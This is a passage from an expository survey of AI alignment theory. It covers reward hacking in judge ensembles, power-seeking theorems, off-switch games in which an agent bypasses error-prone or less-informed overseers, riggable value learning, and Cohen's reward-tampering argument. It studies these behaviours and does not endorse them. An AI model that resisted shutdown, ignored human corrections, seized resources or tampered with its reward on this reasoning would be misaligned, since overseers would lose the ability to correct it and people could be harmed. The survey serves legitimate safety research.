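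A pessimistic agent's behaviour under uncertainty depends on the reference point its designer chooses. Adding the same amount to every option's value under one hypothesis doesn't affect a robot that averages over hypotheses, but it can change what a robot that judges options by their worst case chooses. The designer therefore has to pick a reference option that is worth 0 on every hypothesis, and the agent will abandon it only for an option that is better on all of them. If the reference is staying put, a robot that knows little about its surroundings stays put, which is sensible if it has a saw but not if it is supposed to bring a patient's medicine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using the robot's average behaviour in training as the reference instead, though they suspect that the right choice depends on the situation.

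### Errors that all the hypotheses share

Pessimism only helps where the hypotheses disagree. If all ten reward models overrate flattery, the flattering answer gets ten high scores with no spread, so it passes every rule in the table. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted in ensembles for this reason. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members started from separately pretrained models, but the members still made similar mistakes.

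Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured the effect mathematically. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. For *J* judges, the error in their average score has a variance of 1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*, while their expected disagreement is (1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*. With five judges, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the error in the average | Expected disagreement |
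|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The judges disagree least when their average is least reliable. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred judges is slightly less reliable than the average of two independent ones.

Analyzing the scores alone also cannot reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every judge 5 points too high. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores are identical in the two cases, so finding the error takes further assumptions or an outside check. If the check is imperfect, its errors look exactly like an error that the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge.

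Optimisation makes a shared error worse because it searches for answers whose scores the error inflates. In Afrin and Shihab's model, a system picks the highest-scoring of *K* answers. Their upper limit on how much that score overstates the answer's value is a fixed offset plus a term proportional to √(log *K*). That term is about 1.7 times as large for a thousand answers as for ten.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a compatible result for training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. A large enough ensemble of reward models performs as well as the true reward if its members' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if the members share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school mathematics problems using the judgements of several other models. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judges'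 combined score kept rising. An agent that is unsure of its objective has the same problem if all its hypotheses contain the same mistake.

### Resources that serve every hypothesis

The same things can also be useful under different hypotheses. Suppose the robot with a room to paint will learn tomorrow whether the owner prefers red or blue. The shop has one tin of each left, and another customer will take both in the morning. The right colour is worth 10, and grey, which the robot already has, is worth 2. Each tin costs 0.5.

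| Purchase today | If the owner prefers red | If the owner prefers blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red only | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Both tins | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot buys both tins, whether it goes by the average or by the worst case. None of the objectives it considers possible counts against the purchase, so even a pessimistic rule allows it, and having both tins keeps the robot's options open. A robot that was certain red was the right colour would have left the blue tin for the other customer, so uncertainty makes this robot take more. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and continued operation, which help with almost any goal.

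Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from state *s* under a given reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the first factor converts the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2. If it could settle in the better of two states, its power would be 2/3, and with nine states to choose from it would be 9/10.

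The formula finds the best plan for each reward function and then averages the values of those plans. The garden robot made the same kind of calculation when it valued waiting at 5. Power is therefore roughly the value of a position to an agent that will learn its objective before it has to choose. An agent that expects to learn its objective has a reason to seek power in this sense, and shutting down before it has learned anything would give up its options.

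Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. By "most" they mean most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. If a very patient agent can end up either shut down or in one of nine other lasting states, and all ten have different rewards, shutdown is best in only one arrangement in ten. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the arrangements aren't equally likely in practice. Their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite, fully observed environments.

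Even in such environments, seeking more power isn't always the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects to counting reward functions at all. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, the number of states is weak evidence of what it will do, and so is the fact that there is only one shutdown state.

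The objection matters for uncertain agents because their hypotheses aren't random arrangements of rewards. An agent that learns from people would probably assign similar values to different ways of counting sheep. It might also suspect that its owner cares about the other customer. If the robot thought that taking both tins would be worth −20 on some hypothesis, a worst-case rule would stop it, and an averaging rule would too if that hypothesis were likely enough. An uncertain agent would want to take resources under every hypothesis only if none of its hypotheses included the harm of taking them.

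In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees and randomly generated goals to defend part of the claim that agents will tend to seek power. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because one option may give more control over some outcomes and another over different ones. Neither option then counts as more powerful until the agent's goals are known. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be well placed whichever hypothesis about its objective was true, so its uncertainty would give it little reason to hold back.

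## When the person's answer is not worth having

Even when there is somebody to ask, an agent has reason to ask only if it expects a useful answer. Theorem 1 guarantees a useful answer by assuming that the person approves every good action and stops every bad one (premise 3) and that the robot always gains from free information (premise 4). But people can press the wrong button or know less than the robot, and some reasonable decision rules favour not knowing. How much human error an uncertain agent will tolerate depends mostly on what it already believes.

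### A person who makes small mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who is noisily rational: she chooses better options more often than worse ones, and errs less when more is at stake. The probability that she lets an action worth *U* go ahead is

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 1 she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. As β falls towards zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decision approaches a coin toss.

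Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better. *C* is a correction, in which she stops an action the robot expects to be good or approves one it expects to be bad.

1. Deferring is worth E[π(*U*) · *U*]. If her decision had nothing to do with *U*, this would equal μ · E[π]. For a bell curve, a standard identity called Stein's lemma gives the exact difference that the connection makes: E[π(*U*) · *U*] = μ · E[π] + σ² · E[π′].
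2. If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ² · E[π′] − μ · (1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action.
3. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. That leaves σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she approves an action the robot would have dropped. In both cases the last factor is Pr(*C*).

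The term |μ| · Pr(*C*) is what the robot would expect to lose by deferring if the person's corrections were random and unrelated to *U*. The other term, the value of her judgement, grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to *U*. For a noisily rational person, the slope of that response is π(1 − π)/β, which is small if she decides almost at random or is so predictable that the robot learns nothing from her. If the average slope isn't positive, the robot never has a reason to defer.

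The table works this out for a robot that expects the action to be worth 1.

| Standard deviation | Value of her judgement | Loss from random corrections | Δ at β = 1 | Δ if she is rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 | 0.763 |

The robot does better to bypass the person in the first row, but the same person is worth asking in two other rows. If the robot's mean were exactly 0, it would defer to anyone whose decisions were even slightly better than chance, because it would lose nothing by giving up its own guess.

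Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the first row with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think the car should not offer such a young passenger a prominent button for turning it off. The car is nearly certain of what it should do, and the toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. The problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and they note that the argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

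### How many wrong answers it takes

Under the noisily rational model, people's errors vanish as the stakes rise. This is too optimistic for a toddler, whose errors don't vanish. Neth assumes instead that Alice's answer is wrong with a fixed probability *e*, whether or not she would like the hotel, perhaps because of a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception.

In Neth's second hotel case, where the hotel's value to Alice ranges from −10 to 90 and Rob is 90% sure that she would like it, deferring to a reliable Alice was worth 40.5 and booking outright 40. If Alice errs with probability *e*, she approves a good booking (worth 45 on average) with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one (worth −5 on average) with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 45 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 5 × *e* = 40.5 − 41*e*, which is less than 40 once *e* exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

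So Rob books without asking once roughly one in eighty of Alice's answers is wrong. In the first hotel case, where the range is −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* and booking is worth 10, so Rob has an incentive to defer until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time.

The same arithmetic works for any beliefs. Let *G* be the chance that the action is good times its average value when it is good, and *L* the chance that it is bad times its average loss when it is bad. Deferring is worth *G* − (*G* + *L*)*e*, and the robot tolerates an error rate *e* of up to min(*G*, *L*)/(*G* + *L*). This limit can't exceed one half, and it gets close to zero when the robot is nearly sure whether the action is good or bad.

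Alice's refusal can change what Rob believes about her without stopping Rob from booking. Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time, and she says no. Rob now thinks there is an 84% chance that she would dislike the hotel. It would still prefer to book, because a 16% chance of gaining 45 outweighs an 84% chance of losing 5. Asking Alice while free to ignore her answer is therefore worth 40 to Rob, the same as not asking. Asking and being bound by her answer is worth slightly less.

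People may also be more prone to one kind of error than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows for this, and for beliefs of any shape. It shows that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth the expected gain from good actions she approves minus the expected loss from bad actions she approves. (The published theorem has a misprint in the loss term, but the last line of the proof has it right.)

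In Neth's second case, deferring is worth 40.5 × (1 − chance of a wrong refusal) − 0.5 × (chance of a wrong approval), and acting without asking is worth 40. If Alice approved every good hotel and nine out of ten bad ones, Rob would still have a tiny reason to defer, since deferring would be worth 40.05. He would have no reason to defer if she stopped every bad hotel but also refused 2% of the good ones, because deferring would then be worth 39.7. A robot that is confident in its plan therefore defers to an overseer who approves almost everything and bypasses one who is slightly too careful, which is close to the reverse of what most people would want.

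*A Game-Theoretic Analysis* gets these results by treating a person who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody sets out to minimise their own utility. But with only two options, picking the worse one minimises utility, so the objection doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Is the robot wrong to go ahead?

Neth accepts that Rob is behaving sensibly if Rob's prior is reasonable. A good assistant might well book the room if Alice probably pressed the wrong button or stands to lose very little. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down people's preferences correctly, since the agent would defer whenever it had them wrong. Once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, and Neth sees no reason to think a good prior is easier to write than a good reward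 function.

The 1.2% figure also comes from a case in which Rob thinks he has little to lose. If the bookings Alice would dislike were worth −500 on average instead of −5, Rob would keep deferring until she was wrong about 45% of the time. An agent that takes the possibility of disaster seriously will tolerate much more human error before it stops deferring. But this helps only if its prior gives the disaster enough weight. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that thought people would hardly mind the colour would be in the same position as the confident Rob, whatever people actually thought.

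Neth doubts that designers could avoid the problem by building an agent that never suspects people of misleading it, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology. Neth also argues that even a rare failure to defer could matter if it caused something irreversible, and that such failures may not be rare, because misleading signals about preferences are common in ordinary life.

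### Obedience that fades with learning

The off-switch game ends after one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. The person giving the orders is noisily rational and knows her own preferences. The robot sees each option's features, such as a hotel's comfort and price, and infers from her orders how much weight she gives each feature.

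A robot that acts on its average estimate of those weights expects to do at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can also choose to obey. Milli and colleagues proved that the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. In that case, every hypothesis consistent with her past orders also ranks her latest order first. If she sometimes gives mistaken orders, the robot gains by disobeying some of them.

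In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned. In the limit, it follows an order only when the action ordered is best. A more error-prone person can eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

The way the robot forms its estimate affects how soon it starts to disobey. Milli and colleagues compared the average estimate with the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the weights that best explain the orders. A robot using maximum likelihood, with a generous cap on the size of the weights, disobeys its first order only if no set of weights could make that order right. For example, a hotel can't be anybody's best choice under this model if another hotel scores higher on everything and a third scores lower on everything.

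This robot also chooses the same action if it misjudges β, the measure of how careful the person is, because the error only multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor. The theoretically best robot is more fragile because it has a prior and must use β to decide how far the person's orders should outweigh that prior. If it misjudges β, it gets that balance wrong.

Errors about what the person could care about matter more. A simulated robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When the model lacked some relevant features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues suggest starting with a period of strict obedience, ten orders in their test, during which the robot checks how often its model could have made sense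 of each order by itself. If that happens too rarely, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm later when they weren't. During the trial period, though, the robot obeys because of a rule written by the designer, not because of its uncertainty.

### Choices that only look like mistakes

The models discussed so far specify how uncertain the robot is. Benavoli and colleagues instead derive the robot's uncertainty from data. They use a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends the other a message about it. The person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot fits a model to these choices, suggests an alternative to the person's current plan, and then acts, does nothing or defers.

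As in the original off-switch game, a robot needs some uncertainty before it will defer to a person who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a thousand cases, each with thirty noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and the three methods they used to calculate it gave similar results. An approximate estimate of uncertainty was therefore enough, at least in these small problems.

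If messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise an assistant for asking. They also prove that the person has no incentive to lie, because the robot is trying to get her what she wants. Neth's worry about strategic lies therefore applies only outside this model, for example when two people compete for the same robot's help.

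Their most practical result concerns people who are rational but can't always compare their options. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and price but hasn't settled how much weight to give each. One hotel scores 8 for comfort and 3 for price, and another scores 5 and 7. If she has to choose, she takes the first when she gives comfort more than about 57% of the weight, and the second otherwise. Her weighting drifts a little from day to day, so she picks the first hotel on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She would choose a hotel scoring 9 and 8 over either of them, whatever her weighting.

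A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her reversals as errors. If it is also sure what that function is, it will have no incentive to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues proved this for a person whose weighting varies randomly around a fixed value. They point out that developers usually collect data for aligning language models the same way, by making people pick one of two answers, a procedure they call flawed from the start.

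Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. Then no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a robot with several utility functions may be unable to compare deferring with acting.

### A rational person who knows less than the agent

A person can reason perfectly and still give a poor answer because she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) gives the person and the assistant different parts of the relevant information. The two still want the same thing, and asking still carries no penalty.

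In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code to delete the files, and only the assistant can see whether that code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

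| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The person can't see the code, so she decides by the average payoff for each version. On version 1.0 the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The expected payoff of always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

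If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the person still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, but the pair also collect the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0. Their payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest they can reach without talking. So the best assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and it doesn't know which version she has. This works best because legacy code can do little harm and she would often have stopped it needlessly.

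If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, it could ask every time, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved the general result that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has seen. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask.

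Between these extremes the effect of information is hard to predict. One variant of the file game has three versions of the operating system. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks, and the payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about only one of two kinds of code and runs the other immediately, and the payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information improves the outcome but gives her fewer chances to veto. Taking information away from the assistant can also make it ask less often.

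Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send one more kind of message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that rarely does. The extra message lets the person handle the delicate cases well, provided the assistant deals with the routine ones itself. If the assistant has enough kinds of message to describe everything it sees, it can go back to always asking. Limiting what the person can tell the assistant can also make it ask less.

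In all these examples the agent avoids shutdown for the person's benefit, as measured by the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it is worrying. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. The basic situation seems common enough, since an assistant that has read a thousand files will usually know things its user doesn't.

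### Agents that would rather not know

Premise 4 can fail even if the person is well informed. Neth argues that some reasonable agents would turn down free information, and so might not ask the person.

A risk-averse agent may prefer not to hear the person's answer. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose Alice is equally likely to value a booking at 10 or −10, and her answer is right 80% of the time. For an ordinary agent, asking is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 3. For the risk-averse agent, asking is worth −10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3, so it would rather do nothing, which is worth 0. Yet if it heard a yes, it would value the booking at −10 + 0.8² × 20 =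 2.8 and go ahead. It avoids asking because a mistaken yes could lead it to make a bad booking.

A risk-averse robot fails by doing too little. In the off-switch game, giving extra weight to bad outcomes lowers the value of acting without asking more than it lowers the value of asking, so risk aversion alone doesn't give a robot a new reason to override anyone.

Ambiguity aversion can make an AI agent prefer to act without hearing a person's answer. Suppose Rob, an AI agent, is 60% sure that Alice would like a hotel, and booking it is worth 30 if she would and −20 if she wouldn't. Rob also has no idea how likely it is that a faulty line will swap her yes and no. Before she answers, booking has an expected value of 10. After either answer, the probability that she would like the hotel could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how likely a swap is. If Rob judges each option by its lowest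 possible expected value, it will then do nothing, because that value is −20 for booking. Rob can foresee this, so by its own standard it is better to book without listening.

Agents may also doubt their own reasoning. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth shows that an agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in at least one situation.

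How serious this is depends on how much the agent stood to gain. Drawing the opposite conclusion from Alice's answer has the same effect as mishearing her. Rob could therefore give such a mistake a probability of up to 31% in the first hotel case and still want to ask, but only up to about 1.2% in the second.

All three arguments also assume some chance of error. If the person's decision is always right and takes effect automatically, deferring does at least as well as any other move, whatever *U* turns out to be. Even a robot that disliked risk or ambiguity would then have no reason to avoid deferring.

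A referee suggested to Neth that if unusual decision rules are dangerous, designers should not use them. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want agents that decide as they do.

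## When the agent can influence what it learns

A bad phone line garbles Alice's answers at random, regardless of which answers Rob would prefer. Premise 5 goes further and assumes that Rob can't influence what it learns. A real assistant can, because it chooses whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. If it will later judge its results by the objective it has learned, it may prefer to learn one that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015) named this problem motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Good's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem assumes that observing something doesn't change it.

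### Cake or death

In Armstrong's main example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent assigns equal probability to the hypotheses that it should bake people cakes and that it should kill them. The first hypothesis gives 1 point per cake and the second gives 1 point per death. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which hypothesis is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

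If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the cake. The value of asking depends on how the agent judges what it will do afterwards.

| How the agent judges asking | If the answer is "cake" | If the answer is "death" | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its present beliefs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
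| By the values it will end up with | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will end up with, already knowing the answer will be "cake" | 1 | Can't happen | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent in the first row doesn't ask because it gives cake only half weight today, and by that measure a future devoted to baking is a waste. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that designers can easily build it in by accident. The second agent takes into account that if the programmer says "cake", cake will have been right, so it asks for the same reason Rob asks Alice.

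The third agent also judges its actions by the values it will hold later, but it already knows what the programmer will say. Its beliefs about right and wrong change only when it hears an answer, not when it predicts one. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can keep counting three deaths as 1.5. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would be eager to ask. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3, while not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 to hear an answer it already knew.

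An ordinary Bayesian agent can't plan to shift its beliefs about facts in a chosen direction, because if it is sure that the evidence will point to rain, it already expects rain. Armstrong proposed the same rule for values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its current probability for each hypothesis must equal its expected later probability for that hypothesis. Asking may still move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the two results are equally likely.

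This rule is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one option or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source then told it that the hard one was right, it would make one of those, worth 1. So it has a reason to avoid the source, even though its probability for cake would still average one half. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold given any fact. For example, given that death is the easy option, asking must not change the expected probability of cake. The stronger rule removes the incentive, but Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that follows it and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

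Armstrong also offered a cruder solution, which extends utility indifference so that the agent has no reason to hasten or prevent changes in its values. But the agent then has no reason to seek out its true objective either, and it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

Armstrong had presented the example earlier in a blog post, *Cake, or death!*, and a reader of that post attributed the problem to how a possible world is defined. If a world includes what the programmer would say if asked, an agent that knows the answer would be "cake" is in a cake world whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

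### Learning that the agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states that idea as formal conditions. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as a reward function. The reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let *e*(*h*) be the average reward function after a history *h*, weighted by the probabilities that the learning process assigns. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward,

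Σ *P*(*h* | π) · *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be right, so that the agent learns about its objective only by finding out which environment it is in:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*),

where μ stands for each possible environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

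| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent. In the middle row, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But in one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child would then become certain of banking after asking her and of medicine after asking him, so the environment alone can't determine which career is right.

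An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child in the last row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor, even though both bankers and doctors would consider that choice worse. Armstrong and colleagues proved that relabelling the reward functions of any riggable process can produce this kind of self-defeating behaviour.

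Unriggable processes avoid such certain losses but still allow manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it does so, there is an even chance that its final reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

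Armstrong and colleagues proposed using counterfactuals to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent learns nothing about its objective by tampering with the envelope.

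They compared this method with ordinary learning in a small grid world containing both parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
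| Independent, each equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agree, each answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents and went for the money, because it could count the money as half right until it asked. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

The counterfactual learner's designer must specify in advance exactly what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. The learner must also work out what would have happened in its absence. The largest drawback is the loss of flexibility. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That conflicts with corrigibility, since programmers may need to correct the way the agent learns. An algebraic adjustment is enough to make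 a process merely unriggable, but the chess player could still reverse its reward.

Developers have reasons to want a reward function that can change during learning. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for reward functions that adapt to each user. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reported satisfaction could adjust it as the agent learns. By the standard of Armstrong and colleagues, this process is almost certainly riggable.

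An assistance game satisfies the stricter condition in theory, because the true objective is fixed before either player moves. In practice, this protects people only if the agent's model of them accounts for the agent's influence on them. Suppose Alice would always say yes to the first hotel if Rob described it flatteringly. If Rob assumes every yes is sincere, Rob expects 30 from flattery and 18 from a plain question. If Rob accounts for the effect of flattery, Rob expects only 10 from it and does better to ask plainly.

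### Intervening in the reward signal

An agent might also interfere with the signal that gives it evidence about its objective. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward, which makes it a special case of reward hacking. Specifying the reward more carefully doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can still tamper with how the reward is measured. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent that is unsure what its reward stands for would have a reason to tamper with the measurement.

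In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent has to learn what makes the number go up. Under the "distal" hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box, and under the "proximal" hypothesis, it is the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent's experience supports both hypotheses equally. If the numbers ever differed, the reward would match the one the camera records, so no observation can refute the proximal hypothesis. Designers can't easily fix this by marking some rewards as mistakes, since the agent can adopt a new proximal hypothesis that covers only unmarked rewards.

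The value of information then gives this agent a reason to experiment, just as it gives Rob a reason to ask. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 10%, and ordinary work earns a reward of 0.7 a day on either hypothesis. Controlling the signal would earn 1 a day if the proximal hypothesis is true and nothing if the distal one is. Over a thousand days, ordinary work earns 700. If the agent spends the first day testing and then does whichever earns more, it expects 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 999 × 0.7, or about 729. If the test confirmed the proximal hypothesis, the agent would want to secure the signal permanently, and people who might interrupt it would be obstacles. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would kill everyone.

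Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The right-hand column gives cases where each assumption might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | It pursues goals acquired in training and gives no thought to reward |
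| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It judges plans by their worst plausible result |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis | It knows only chess, so "winning earns reward" is by far the simplest explanation |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses at little cost | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | It works in physical isolation, together with the person who gives the rewards |
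| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | It isn't much more capable than people |

Critics have mostly attacked the first assumption. The researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. Similarly, a breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may get dogs that do tricks well without knowing the breeder's criteria. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only if it works out what produces a good score and pursues it. This is a good argument that a capable agent will reason about reward, but a weaker argument that it will want reward by any means, since someone can study a game's scoring closely without wanting to alter the scoreboard.

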